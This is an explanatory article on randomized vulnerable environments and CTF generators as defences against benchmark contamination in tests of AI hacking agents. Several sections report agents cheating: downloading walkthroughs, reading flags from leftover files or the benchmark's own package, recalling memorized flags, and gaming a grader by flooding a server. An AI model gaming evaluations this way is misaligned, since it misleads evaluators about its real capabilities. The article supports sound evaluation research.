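# Randomized vulnerable environments as a defence against benchmark contamination

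## Memorized solutions and regenerated environments

A randomized vulnerable environment is a computer, or a small network of computers, that software builds with deliberate security flaws and builds differently each time. Teachers and competition organizers use such environments so that students cannot copy one another's answers. People who test how well AI agents (language models that run commands, read the output and decide what to do next) can break into computers have a similar problem. Many of their tests and solutions are available online, so an agent may pass because it saw the answer in training or found it during the test. This problem is called benchmark contamination. Building a new environment for every test is one defence, but how well it works depends on how much the environments differ and whether scores from different environments are comparable.

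### The tests

The usual exercise is the capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, in which the player exploits or analyses a deliberately flawed system to recover a secret string, the flag, as proof of the solve. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) collects 40 such challenges from four professional-level competitions. In one of them, the agent receives the source code of a login page containing a dummy flag, while the real flag is on a running server that the agent can reach only over the network. The agent scores 1 if it produces the right flag and 0 otherwise. Each task also has a reference solution, which Zhang and colleagues run automatically to confirm that the challenge still builds and can be solved.

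CTF challenges are appealing partly because a program can score them, and partly because human competitors' solve times show how hard they are. The first team to solve a Cybench task took between 2 minutes and almost 25 hours, depending on the task. Zhang and colleagues concede that a CTF challenge typically shows only one skill, and that some are toy puzzles, but they think carefully chosen ones are effective proxies for real hacking.

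A vulnerable virtual machine is closer to practice. It is a whole emulated computer, including the operating system, on which someone has installed insecure services. A cyber range is larger still: an isolated network of real or emulated machines built for attack and defence exercises. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses ranges as well as CTF challenges because even expert CTF challenges test particular skills in isolation, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps across several machines and network segments, according to its report on an Anthropic model, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). One of its ranges simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) reports that the institute started with adapted public CTF challenges but found that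 they lacked realism and complexity.

Much of the material in circulation is reused. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) lists the origins of three established AI benchmarks, including Cybench. Of the other two, one took its 100 challenges from picoCTF, a platform for high-school students, and the other took 200 from the university competition CSAW. After a competition, players and organizers often publish write-ups of how they solved each challenge. Vulnerable virtual machines have the same problem. In *Security Scenario Generator (SecGen)*, Schreuders, Shaw and colleagues (2017) complained on behalf of teachers that a static machine needs solving only once before a write-up is available. They wrote a program that builds randomized machines for teachers to use.

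### Two routes to a ready-made answer

Training contamination occurs when a model's training data included a test's tasks or solutions. In *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish exact contamination, where the same item appears in both training and test data, from syntactic contamination, where the training data contains a reworded version of a test item. They count both as contamination, but note that researchers dispute the second because it is hard to tell recall from reasoning once the wording has changed.

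Solution lookup happens during the test, when the agent finds the answer online or in files left in the environment, such as configuration files or a project's version history that contains the eventual fix. In a 2025 post on cheating by agents, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, distinguishes lookup from memorization and notes that lookup can occur even when the test is newer than the model and the model can't have memorized the answer.

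Cutting off internet access stops an agent from fetching a write-up but not from recalling one it has memorized. Choosing recent challenges, as Zhang and colleagues did, helps against memorization until the next model trains on newer data. A freshly generated environment helps against both fetching and memorization, since nobody can have published a write-up of it yet. It does not protect against leftover files, because an agent can read a random flag in a forgotten configuration file as easily as a fixed one. It also does not prevent what CAISI calls grader gaming, where an agent satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the intended task.

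A correct flag does not show how the agent got it. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) use the record of an agent's actions to separate flags obtained through a real exploit from flags that the agent recalled, looked up, guessed or found exposed. *CTFusion* (2026) documents contamination and cheating in fixed CTF benchmarks.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that answer questions by searching the web, grades leaks by how much a search result reveals: the name of the benchmark, the source passage behind a question, or the question with its answer. The middle grade is hard to judge in security tests, because a page about the flaw in a test machine narrows the search a great deal but may also be the page a professional would consult.

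### What a model may bring to the test

Suppose that a small joinery firm has a web server called *pelham-web*. It runs a booking application on port 8080 with a publicly documented flaw that lets a visitor obtain an ordinary account on the server. A settings file there contains the password of a backup account that can log in to a second machine, *pelham-files*, where the flag is stored among the invoices. An evaluator publishes this as a test, and somebody posts a write-up of the solution.

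A model trained on that write-up may have memorized the flag, in which case the agent can submit it without touching the server. It may have memorized the procedure, as a list of commands with the specific hostname, port and password. Or it may have learned only general knowledge, for instance that some versions of the booking application have this flaw, how such flaws work, and that settings files are a good place to look for passwords.

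Recalling the flag is no evidence of skill, and replaying the commands is little better. General knowledge, however, may be part of what the evaluator set out to measure. A penetration tester, someone a company hires to attack its own systems, is useful partly because she knows many published vulnerabilities. Several tests allow such knowledge. CVE-Bench, one of the benchmarks in CAISI's post, requires an exploit for a vulnerability from the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVEs). *ExploitBench* (2026) goes further and supplies the program's source history up to and including the repair, so knowing about the flaw gives no unfair advantage, and the score depends on how far the agent gets in exploiting it. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can judge if a vulnerability is exploitable, agents may search for background on the vulnerability, but the benchmark's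 answers are not online.

Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) are more suspicious in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*. They write that a benchmark made from last year's CVEs "measures familiarity with last year's problems", and that an agent with access to outside sources can look capable when it is mostly retrieving. The disagreement seems to be largely about purpose. Knowledge of old vulnerabilities ought to count when evaluators want to know whether an agent could break into servers that their owners have neglected to patch, because that knowledge is part of the threat. But a documented flaw is a poor test of whether the agent could find flaws that nobody has reported, however the evaluator disguises it, so a generator that draws on catalogued vulnerabilities can serve only the first purpose.

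Abdelnabi and colleagues also hypothesize that familiarity with the format of CTF challenges raises a model's scores even if it has never seen the test challenges. If so, new instances in the same format would not remove the advantage.

### Four levels of randomization

A generator is software that builds vulnerable environments from a specification and random choices. The template is the part of a generated task that stays fixed, and each environment built from it is an instance. A number called the seed determines the random choices, so the evaluator can rebuild the same instance.

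The joinery firm can serve as a template. Each level in the table includes the previous level's changes and adds its own.

| Level | What the generator changes | Remembered flag | Remembered procedure | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The flag | Fails | Works as written | Works |
| 2 | Hostnames, ports and credentials | Fails | Works once the agent fills in the new values | Works |
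| 3 | The service and its vulnerability | Fails | Works in full only if the old vulnerability comes up again; otherwise the outline of the route survives | Works if it covers the new vulnerability |
| 4 | Where the vulnerabilities are and how the hosts connect | Fails | Survives in fragments | Works on single steps; the agent has to find the route |

At level 1, only the random string in the invoices folder on *pelham-files* changes. The agent can still enter the commands from the write-up and read the new flag at the end. Burket, Chapman and colleagues, who introduced generated challenges into the PicoCTF school competition, noted in *Automatic Problem Generation for Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (2015) that separate flags stop teams from sharing flags but not from sharing the method. Separate flags also help detect copying, because a team that submits the flag of an instance it never received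 has almost certainly copied it. An evaluator can use the same check on an agent. Most of PicoCTF's generated flags were a hash (a scrambled fingerprint) of the instance number and a secret, so the scorer could recompute the right answer for any instance without storing it.

Level 2 renames the server, moves the booking application to another port and issues a new backup password. The old commands fail if the agent runs them unchanged. But the settings file is still where it was and the password in it still opens the file server, so an agent that remembers the write-up only has to look up the current values. Finding the new port takes a scan, which is weak evidence of skill. One PicoCTF challenge has the same structure. Its generator encrypts a message by shifting each letter *n* places along the alphabet and draws a new *n* each time, but a player who knows the trick can try all 26 shifts.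 Levels 1 and 2 are both surface variation, meaning that they change names, addresses, credentials or flags but leave the solution steps the same.

Structural variation, which begins at level 3, changes which vulnerabilities are present, where they are or how they connect, so that the solution steps differ. The generator may replace the booking application with a file-transfer service that has carelessly set permissions, or with a wiki that has some other documented flaw. The opening commands of the write-up then target a program that is not installed. The agent still knows the outline, which is to get onto the web server, read the settings and move to the file server. If the generator chooses from eight vulnerabilities and each has its own write-up, an agent that has memorized all eight write-ups needs only to recognize which vulnerability it faces. As before, whether that is contamination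 or competence depends on the purpose of the test.

Level 4 also removes the outline. The flawed service might be on a receptionist's desktop computer instead of the web server, and the backup password might open a print server from which the agent has to find another route. General knowledge helps at each machine, but no single memorized write-up gives the order of the steps, so the agent has to map the network and abandon dead ends. AISI builds its ranges to test abilities close to these. The gain depends on having many different layouts, however, because three write-ups would cover a test with only three layouts.

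### Novelty and comparable difficulty

An evaluator wants every instance to be new to the agent but equally hard, so that scores are comparable. These requirements conflict. If only the flag changes, every instance takes the same work, which keeps difficulty equal but also means that much of what an agent remembers still applies. Burket and colleagues built some prototypes that altered the underlying problem more deeply, but kept them out of the 2014 competition because they could not be sure that the instances were similarly difficult. They also doubted that the method would suit experts. A good hard challenge often depends on a rare flaw or a surprising combination of flaws, which stops being surprising once a generator has reproduced it many times.

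Testers of other AI skills face a similar choice between fixed and changing tests. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of software-repair agents, recommends fixed tests for comparing methods under a stable protocol and tests that change where contamination is the main worry. Abdelnabi and colleagues propose running a stable set of tasks for comparison over time alongside a set that keeps changing.

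Environments generated from the same template can differ in difficulty. One seed of the joinery template might put a flawed service on the file server itself, so that the agent reaches the invoices in a single step, while another might put four machines between the agent and the invoices. The same model would have a high chance of success on the first and a low chance on the second. Instance variance is the spread in a given model's true success probability across instances of one template. When it is large, two models tested on different seeds may score differently only because of the seeds they received. Giving both models the same seeds removes that source of error, but an evaluator who keeps those seeds for next year's models has a fixed test again, and its solutions can leak.

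## Generators for classrooms, competitions and early AI tests

Universities and student competitions were generating vulnerable environments before researchers tested language models with generated tasks, and left a record of how the method works on people. SecGen, which Schreuders and colleagues wrote for teachers, varies more of the environment than most of these generators do. It can change which vulnerabilities a machine has, while the school competition picoCTF and several university homework systems mainly change flags, passwords and port numbers.

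### How SecGen builds a machine

To use SecGen, a teacher first writes a scenario, a text file in XML (a format of nested, labelled elements) that describes the machines she wants. She can ask for a specific vulnerability by its CVE number, any vulnerability in a file-transfer service, or any vulnerability attackers can reach over the network. SecGen randomly chooses whatever she doesn't specify.

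The default scenario specifies one Linux machine with two vulnerabilities, an ordinary network service and a connection to a private network. One vulnerability must be remote (exploitable over the network) and give an ordinary user's access. The other must be local (exploitable only by somebody already on the machine) and give root access, which is full control. The attacker therefore has to find and use the remote vulnerability first, then the local one.

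SecGen fills the places in a scenario with modules, each of which adds one thing. By 2017 it had more than 100 modules. Of these, 24 installed vulnerabilities, 11 installed reasonably secure services such as databases and web servers, and 11 made other changes, such as adding user accounts or a firewall. Another 45 produced content, including passwords, staff names and flags, and 13 encoders transformed text, for instance by encrypting it.

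Every module comes with a file of attributes. For a vulnerability, these include whether it is remote or local, what access it gives, its CVE number, a severity score and a difficulty level. SecGen discards the modules whose attributes do not match the scenario and picks at random among the rest. The attributes can also list dependencies, which SecGen then adds, and conflicts, which it keeps out. For example, one module installs a vulnerable copy of DistCC, a program that distributes compiling across several computers. The module conflicts with every other copy of DistCC, so SecGen will not install a secure copy beside the vulnerable one.

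Modules also accept inputs, a feature Schreuders and colleagues call parameterization. A service may take a port number, and a vulnerability may take the text it reveals to a successful attacker. Inputs can also come from other modules, which is called nesting. For example, one module produces a flag, an encoder scrambles it, and a badly configured file share exposes the result. If the scenario does not specify an encoder, SecGen picks one. A scenario can also store a generated value and use it in several places, so that an invented employee of the joinery firm appears on its website and has an account on its server.

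SecGen works in two stages. In stage 1, it reads the scenario and modules, makes every random choice, generates the content and writes the result to a project folder. In stage 2, Vagrant, which creates virtual machines from a text description, builds the machines from that folder, and Puppet, which configures computers automatically, installs their software. Since stage 2 makes no random choices, an evaluator who keeps the project folder should be able to rebuild the same instance for as long as the old software remains available. The folder also contains a list of all the flags, with hints for finding them, so the evaluator has to keep it away from the agent.

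### One scenario, two instances

Suppose that an evaluator runs the default scenario twice. The draws below are invented, although the DistCC module is real.

| Part of the machine | What the scenario requires | Instance A | Instance B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | A remote vulnerability that gives a user's access | DistCC, with a flaw catalogued in 2004 | A chat server with a different documented flaw |
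| Way to full control | A local vulnerability that gives root access | Careless permissions on a system file | An outdated system program |
| Ordinary service | Any | A time server | A database |
| Content | Nothing in particular | A flag in plain text | An encoded flag |

The two instances differ at level 3 of the scale introduced earlier, so a write-up of instance A gives only the outline of the route through instance B. Instance B also requires the attacker to recognize and undo the encoding, and nothing in the scenario compensates for this extra step.

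Pairing vulnerabilities produces many instances from few parts. If 12 of the 24 vulnerability modules fitted the first place and the other 12 fitted the second, the scenario would have 144 possible pairs, but 24 write-ups, one for each module, would cover them all. SecGen includes something close to those write-ups. The attribute file for DistCC, for example, contains a hint, a one-line solution and the name of a ready-made attack in Metasploit, a public collection of attack programs. Because SecGen is open source, a model may have been trained on these files even if no student posted a solution.

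Level 4 would require the layout to change too. Schreuders and colleagues describe a scenario with a web server, an intranet server and a desktop computer, in which students have to breach the web server before they can reach the others. SecGen varies the services and vulnerabilities on these machines, but whoever writes the scenario decides how many machines there are and which one students must breach first.

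### SecGen with students

Schreuders and Ardern (2015), in *Generating randomised virtualised scenarios for ethical hacking and computer security education*, describe using an early version of the generator in a second-year course at Leeds Beckett University. Eight student teams assessed the security of invented organizations with five or six machines each, and the teachers generated all the machines from three scenarios. Schreuders and Ardern call the deployment successful but warn that the generator had so few vulnerabilities that students would stop seeing new ones after a few scenarios. They also kept some vulnerability definitions out of the public release until the collection was larger. AI evaluators have a stronger reason to withhold definitions, since a model cannot have learned a private module's solution from the public code.

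In the later course built on the three-machine scenario, SecGen also generated a company name, employees and a separate brief for each team's security audit. The teachers used SecGen's record of each machine to help with marking. Schreuders and colleagues do not report grades or copying rates for this course, or compare it with a class that used fixed machines.

A one-day competition for 59 students from ten British universities provided more data on SecGen. Teams found between 1 and 18 of the 21 flags on the generated machines, so the event was neither trivial nor impossible. Of the 21 participants who answered a survey, 14 put the difficulty at the midpoint between too easy and too hard, and 81% said they had learned something about security. Students in later years of their courses tended to be less satisfied. But the organizers generated only three machines and apparently gave every team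 the same three. The results therefore show that one set of machines was about the right difficulty for this audience, but not whether a second set from the same scenarios would have been equally hard.

A teacher can control difficulty only through the level in each module's attribute file, for example by restricting a scenario to "medium" vulnerabilities such as the DistCC flaw. The level appears to be the module author's judgement, and Schreuders and colleagues do not report checking it against how students performed. It also does not indicate how hard two medium vulnerabilities are in combination.

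SecGen has grown since, and an index in its repository lists 118 lab scenarios matched to topics in the Cyber Security Body of Knowledge, a reference guide. The project's SecGen introduction also points to a hosted version, Hacktivity, for teachers who do not want to run the program themselves. *Open Source CyBOK Practical Challenges and Learning Resources* (Schreuders, 2024) reports that universities, clubs and events in several countries use SecGen. The open-source project tracker ecosyste.ms recorded new code on 21 March 2025, the day before it last checked the repository.

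### Copied flags in picoCTF

The 2014 picoCTF competition provides much better data on copying. It ran for 12 days and had 3,185 eligible teams of American middle and high school students. Burket and colleagues generated 10 of its 66 challenges, made 100 instances of each and assigned them to teams at random. They counted a submission as a shared flag if it was wrong for the team's own instance but right for another team's.

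Teams submitted 127,412 flags to the ten generated challenges, and 1,081 of these, or 0.84%, were shared flags. That percentage understates copying because players could guess as often as they liked, and about 87% of all submissions were wrong. After excluding repeated attempts by the same team on the same challenge, Burket and colleagues found 530 shared-flag submissions, compared with 16,604 correct submissions. About 460 teams, or 14%, submitted a shared flag at least once, though none of the prize-winning teams did.

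How often teams shared a flag depended partly on how easy it was to pass on. There were 165 cases of sharing in a challenge where the flag was the name of a Disney song, but only three in one where it was a long random string that players could easily find in the source of a web page. When the organizers could trace a copied flag to a likely source, 71% of the cases involved another team from the same school.

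Most of the other traceable flags came from public leaks. Five days into the competition, a player began posting videos of his solutions on YouTube, and submissions of one flag he showed rose sharply among teams for whom it was wrong. Another player asked for help on the programming forum Stack Overflow, where people eventually posted the decrypted message and its flag. Teams with other instances tried that flag in 47 cases, and only 13% of them went on to solve the challenge before the competition ended.

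Overall, teams that first tried a shared flag went on to solve the challenge themselves in 68% of cases. Burket and colleagues take this as an encouraging sign that students who copy still want to solve the problem. But the figure may include teams that asked their source for the method after the shared flag failed, since the scorer would accept the result as an honest solve.

The competition also showed that small changes between instances can alter a challenge's difficulty. One challenge scrambled a message by combining each character with a secret number between 0 and 255. In one of the 100 instances the number was 0, which left the message unchanged and the flag readable. Players submitted more than two right answers for every wrong one on this instance, compared with about ten wrong answers for every right one on the others. If the generator drew the numbers independently, a set of 100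 instances had about a one in three chance of including at least one 0.

A second fault made some instances unfairly hard. The scoring program for one challenge cut off a final *t* or *d* from submitted answers, so it rejected the correct flag in about one instance in thirteen. The organizers had solved several instances by hand before the competition without noticing the fault, which someone testing five instances would have about a two in three chance of missing. They repaired it about half an hour after the competition started.

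Later versions of picoCTF can vary slightly more than the flag. The platform's documentation gives the example of a template that changes the size of a memory buffer, so that a solution written for one instance fails on another. This is still surface variation, because the method of solving the challenge stays the same.

### Homework with personal answers

University courses also have trouble with shared flags. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Using Capture the Flag Games in University Courses*, Vykopal, Švábenský and Chang (2020) examined the server logs of a CTF exercise that students were supposed to complete alone. Some students had solved consecutive challenges implausibly fast or submitted flags without downloading the files they needed. Three eventually confessed to using classmates' flags.

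One remedy is to give each student a different task. *A Scaffolded, Metamorphic CTF for Reverse Engineering* (Feng, 2015) describes MetaCTF, a set of exercises in working out what a program does without its source code. The programs differ between students and change each time the course runs. According to the MetaCTF course page, a student looks for the input that makes her own program print "Good Job" and submits it on a website. Copying a classmate's input doesn't help her, though advice on how to read the program might still help a great deal.

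Chothia and Novakovic, at the University of Birmingham, gave all their students the same virtual machine, which generated different flags for each student the first time it started. They still found three groups that had copied flags or shared a machine, as Vykopal, Švábenský and colleagues (2022) report in *Preventing Cheating in Hands-on Lab Assignments*.

Vykopal and colleagues ran the most closely documented of these classroom trials, in an introductory security course with 207 students at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic. Each student built a small network on their own computer. The software turned an identifier, such as the student's e-mail address, into a seed and used it to set a port number, a username, a password and a secret sentence. The answers to five of the eight homework tasks varied by student. Students had five attempts at each task, and some tasks opened only after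 they had solved the previous one. Of the 195 students who logged in, 160 solved every task.

The teachers checked for copying by looking for wrong answers that would have been right for another student, tasks solved nearly as fast as was physically possible, and submissions that came from the same place or at almost the same time. They found seven suspicious cases, several of which were weak. In one, a student had submitted "asd" as a test entry, which happened to be another student's answer. In another, the students explained that one had borrowed the other's laptop.

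In the most convincing case, a student submitted a classmate's port number 90 seconds before the classmate did. It was wrong for the student's own network, and he submitted the right one within about six minutes, a pattern that may also lie behind some of picoCTF's eventual successes. The student said he had typed a random number, but Vykopal and colleagues think it more likely that he asked his classmate which command to run. Another student admitted to working with his roommate but said they had shared only the steps for one task, which personal answers do not prevent.

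The teachers also picked four students at random to demonstrate their solutions on a video call. One had skipped the work in one task. He was supposed to capture network traffic and find the secret sentence in it, but had instead opened the file on the server that contained the sentence. His answer was correct and specific to him, and the scoring server could not detect how he had obtained it. The demonstration revealed the shortcut, with no help from the randomization. Four students are too few to estimate how common this was.

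Students who could read code had another way to cheat. The software generated the answers on their own computers, so they could in principle have reverse-engineered it and computed the answers without doing the tasks. Vykopal and colleagues judged that this would be harder than the homework. That is probably right for beginners but a poor assumption about an AI agent that reads and runs code quickly, so an evaluator should generate the instance somewhere the agent cannot reach.

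### Automatically inserted bugs

The generators described so far assemble environments from parts that somebody wrote in advance. In *AutoCTF*, Hulin, Davis and colleagues (2017) tried to create the flaws automatically. They extended LAVA, a tool that adds memory errors to existing C programs. LAVA runs a program on a sample input, finds parts of the input that the program hardly uses, and adds code that lets an attacker use those parts to corrupt the program's memory.

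They wanted to reduce costs as much as prevent copying. They estimated from a government contract for an earlier hacking contest that an expert-made challenge cost about $15,000. A person using LAVA could produce and check a new challenge in about an hour, but needed several more hours to prove by hand that an attacker could exploit it.

Hulin and colleagues started with two short programs, of 239 and 364 lines, in which LAVA found 25,937 and 10,856 places where it could insert a bug. The possible bugs were far less varied than these numbers suggest, because they belonged to a handful of types and all used the same two programs. Hulin and colleagues made four challenges from each program, two with bugs inserted by LAVA and two with bugs added by hand. They also scattered harmless extra bugs through the code, so that players could not find the important one just by comparing two versions of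 a program.

Teams from four universities signed up for a week-long competition in May 2017. One dropped out, and the winners solved four of the eight challenges. Hulin and colleagues say the solved challenges indicate that inserted bugs are roughly equivalent to handmade ones, but the evidence for this is limited because only three teams were active and the competition took place during exam season. The challenges were also harder than intended. At New York University, 15 to 20 students took part on the first day, and all but two then gave up.

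Interviews with six players showed that players learned the two programs over the week and used that knowledge in later challenges. Three of the winning team's four solves were on the same program, which the team had studied closely. One experienced player said that because the programs were reused, almost all the difficulty was in exploiting the bug rather than understanding the program. A new bug in a familiar program therefore makes only part of the challenge new, because what a player or model already knows about the program still helps.

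Players also noticed that the inserted code looked artificial. LAVA's bugs took effect only when the input contained a particular value, and the check for that value stood out to anyone reading the program. The extra bugs kept this from being a complete giveaway, but an agent that meets many such programs could still learn to recognize the patterns the tool leaves, which would raise its score without making it better at finding natural bugs. *Adding diversity and realism to LAVA, a vulnerability addition system*, an MIT thesis, later addressed some of this by adding more convincing fake bugs, hiding the path from the input to the bug better, and rewriting the program's own code so that versions differ in more than the flaw.

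### Students who copy and models that remember

The trials in picoCTF and at Masaryk University confirm that separate flags expose copied answers and make them worthless. They provide less evidence of how much copying the generators prevented, because neither Burket and colleagues nor Vykopal and colleagues gave a comparison group the same challenges with fixed flags. The researchers could count the students who tried a borrowed flag, but not those who were deterred from trying one.

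Most students in these trials presumably had not seen a solution when they began, and copying was the exception. But a model trained on every public write-up can use whatever it has memorized on every instance. It does not need to submit a stale flag, because it can follow the remembered method to get the new one. A player who watched a solution video and repeated the steps on his own instance would have passed picoCTF's check in the same way.

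Some of the teachers' other safeguards also work poorly for AI agents. Vykopal and colleagues became suspicious when students finished a task in 58 seconds, because a person should have needed longer to read the instructions, think and do the work. An agent may be that fast without having seen the task before. Checking how the work is done works better for agents, since an evaluator can read the full record of an agent's commands instead of interviewing four students out of 200.

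The rate of copying among students also doesn't show how much a model relies on memory. Even if only one student in a hundred had copied, a model might still have relied on remembered write-ups for most of the challenges it solved. To measure this, an evaluator has to give the same model both the published challenge and a changed version and see how far its success rate falls.

### Generated exploitation tests for language models

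Meta applied the idea to language models in 2024 with *CyberSecEval 2*, by Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues. Some of its tests use small, randomly generated programs. The model reads a program's source code and must supply an input that passes a series of checks or exploits a flaw, such as an unsafe database query or a memory error. Bhatt and colleagues randomized the programs so that a model could not succeed by repeating a published solution.

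The idea resembles MetaCTF and one of the prototypes that Burket and colleagues left out of picoCTF, in which players had to find an input that satisfied a generated set of conditions. Each new program requires a new answer, but the kinds of flaw stay the same, so general knowledge of them still helps. The tests also leave out most of what an intruder does. The model is given the relevant code and does not need to search a network, choose a target or move between machines. Agent tests such as Cybench and AISI's cyber ranges cover more of that work, and they require the evaluator to generate or protect a whole environment instead of a page of code.

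## What evaluation logs and live contests show

The case for generating a new environment for every test depends on how often AI agents use ready-made answers. Researchers who read the logs have found agents copying solutions from the web and from leftover files, usually in a small share of runs. How much models rely on solutions memorized in training is less certain, because an agent that remembers a method leaves much the same log as one that works it out. The main evidence on memorization comes from comparing scores on old and new tasks, and it is mixed.

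### Answers found during the test

In late 2025, CAISI used a language model to search its past evaluation logs for cheating, and people then checked each successful case. On the 40 Cybench tasks, they confirmed four solves that relied on solutions from the web, three by OpenAI's GPT-5 and one by o3, an earlier OpenAI model. They found none by the nine other models in that comparison. In one case, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for text in the flag format and submitted the match.

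Cybench is a small test, so even four solves could affect scores. If GPT-5 had tried each task once and copied the answers to three different tasks, that would have raised its score by up to 7.5 percentage points. The number of attempts varied between models, so the real effect may have been smaller, but CAISI warns that its search may have missed cases. It also suggests that the problem could grow if more capable models are better at finding ways to cheat.

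A new flag (level 1) would have prevented plain copying, but stopping an agent from following the walkthrough's steps would take at least level 3.

Lookup can matter much more when an agent is told to search. *CTFusion* added a web search tool to D-CIPHER, an existing program that lets a language model plan and run attacks on CTF challenges. The success rate on NYU CTF Bench, a set of challenges from the CSAW competitions of 2017 to 2023, rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. *CTFusion* counted 71 lookups in the logs, of which 63 copied a flag and 8 used a write-up. In one of the copying cases, the agent installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained all the flags, and read the answer from it.

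The 12.59% is an average over three models and 180 challenges, or 68 solves out of 540. If the version with web search ran on the same models and challenges, it had 130 solves, 62 more. That is close to the 71 lookups, so copying probably explains most of the gain. The comparison is rough because the paper calls those 71 cases attempts, and the agent might have solved some of those challenges without help.

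The prompt also encouraged this behaviour by telling the agent to start with a web search, and the sample plan for one category of challenge included a search for "techniques and solutions". The researchers argue that human players normally begin by searching too. Searching first is reasonable in a live contest, where nobody has published the answer yet, but on a challenge from 2018 it can turn up the flag itself. The 24.07% therefore reflects what an agent can gain by searching for old challenges, while CAISI's count is better evidence of how often agents copied without such a prompt. Level 1 would have made the 63 copied flags useless, but countering the other eight lookups would have required level 3.

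Some answers were in the test environment itself. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench solution string in a configuration file included by accident. Randomization would not have helped, as with any leftover file. Sometimes organizers supply the answers deliberately. CSAW's *Agentic Automated CTF 2025* (2025), the page for a contest between AI agents, says that the files accompanying its 50 challenges include the true flags, and forbids entrants from hardcoding them.

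CAISI also found grader gaming, which randomization does not prevent either. In its private version of CVE-Bench, several models produced the effect the scorer checked for without exploiting the intended vulnerability. In one task, the agent was supposed to make a server hang by exploiting a particular flaw, but GPT-4o overwhelmed the server with data instead. The same attack would work on a server with a different name, port and flaw if the scorer only checked whether the server had stopped responding. CVE-Bench's developers have since closed several such loopholes.

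Guessing was a minor problem. All 14 models in another CAISI comparison tried to guess the flag on at least one Cybench task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess succeeded. Long random flags would keep guessing ineffective.

Evaluators can also discount copied answers after the test. According to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a coding index run by Artificial Analysis began in August 2026 to give zero to some attempts on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, including attempts that fetched a reference solution from the web. This approach works against lookup, which appears in the log as a search or download, but is much less useful against memorization.

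### Where 1,056 flags came from

Milner and colleagues published the most detailed study of such logs in August 2026. They ran six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 challenges from four benchmarks, including Cybench. Their software ordered each agent's actions and found where the correct flag first appeared. A language model then looked for the first real attack on the target. If the flag came from the target after that attack, the solve counted as genuine. If it came from the target without any such attack, the flag was classed as exposed. When a flag first appeared in the model's reasoning, people decided whether the model had worked it out or remembered it.

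The agents recovered 1,056 flags. Some of the counts below follow from the published totals and percentages.

| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Would randomization have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the target first | 770 | Not a shortcut, unless the agent was following a memorized method |
| Worked it out in its reasoning | 115 | Not a shortcut |
| Found it exposed in the environment | 151 | No |
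| Recalled it from training | 9 | Yes, from level 1 |
| Looked it up outside the environment | 8 | Yes, from level 1, if the agent only copied the flag |
| Guessed it | 1 | Yes, from level 1, with a long random flag |
| Saw it leaked elsewhere in the run | 1 | No |
| Unclear | 1 | Unknown |

Recall and lookup together account for 17 flags, or 1.6%. Exposed flags were almost nine times as common, so a generator would not remove most of the shortcuts Milner and colleagues found. Cybench had the highest share of flags obtained without an attack or sound reasoning, at 31.0%, compared with 8.6% on CTFTiny, a lightweight benchmark.

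These classifications are fairly reliable. Security researchers who checked 92 cases without seeing the verdicts agreed with 93.5% of the genuine-solve verdicts and 86.7% of the exposed-flag verdicts. Milner and colleagues concede that on a very easy challenge, even a person may be unable to tell an exploit from a shortcut. Checking the command that produced the flag for suspicious keywords does not work, because the same command can be honest analysis in one challenge and a way to read an exposed answer in another. When they tried a program that did this, it marked 28.2% of the flags backed by an attack and 29.0% of the unsupported ones as suspicious.

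A larger problem is that the 770 solves counted as genuine include any in which an agent remembered a write-up and carried out its steps, because the agent still attacked the target. The 1.6% therefore covers remembered and borrowed flags, but not remembered methods, which largely still work at levels 1 and 2. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI systems for penetration testing, makes this point about a project that hid the names of 120 publicly available vulnerable systems. A model that can no longer recognize a system by its name may still remember how to exploit the flaw.

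Flag recall may have been more common in earlier tests. Peng and colleagues cite results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a benchmark of old picoCTF challenges. In 38.4% of its runs, the model wrote out commands with invented results instead of running them. The rate of leaked solutions was 14.1%. They suggest that the solutions were more likely to be in the training data because the challenges were old. The 14.1% is not directly comparable with Milner and colleagues' 1.6%, because the models, benchmarks and counting methods differ, but it is a reason not to treat 1.6% as typical. Level 1 would have made those flags useless too.

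Two of the cases that Milner and colleagues describe began with a technical fault. DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the file it was supposed to analyse, but it called the challenge "well-known" and produced the right flag anyway. Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the server in a Cybench task, so it found the solution in the organizers' public repository. With new flags, both runs would have failed, but the failures would not have measured the models' skill, because neither model had a working target. An evaluator who first ran the reference solution over the same connection would have noticed the fault.

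### Old challenges and live contests

*CTFusion* entered agents in live CTF competitions to test them on challenges without published solutions, and compared their results with those on NYU CTF Bench.

Entering a dozen agents as separate teams would distort the competition's rankings, so all the agents share one team account. Software between the agents and the competition keeps a separate record for each agent, so none can see what the others have solved. It passes on only the first correct flag for each challenge and checks later submissions itself. The system works with CTFd, a competition-hosting program that ran at least 45 of the 192 online contests the researchers counted between January and August 2025.

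They entered five of these contests with GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model ran in both D-CIPHER and another agent program, EnIGMA, with up to three attempts per challenge and a limit of about $3 per attempt. On average, the six pairings solved 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the live ones. Every pairing did at least twice as well on the old challenges. The best, GPT-4.1 with EnIGMA, solved 19.4% of the old challenges and 9.7% of the live ones.

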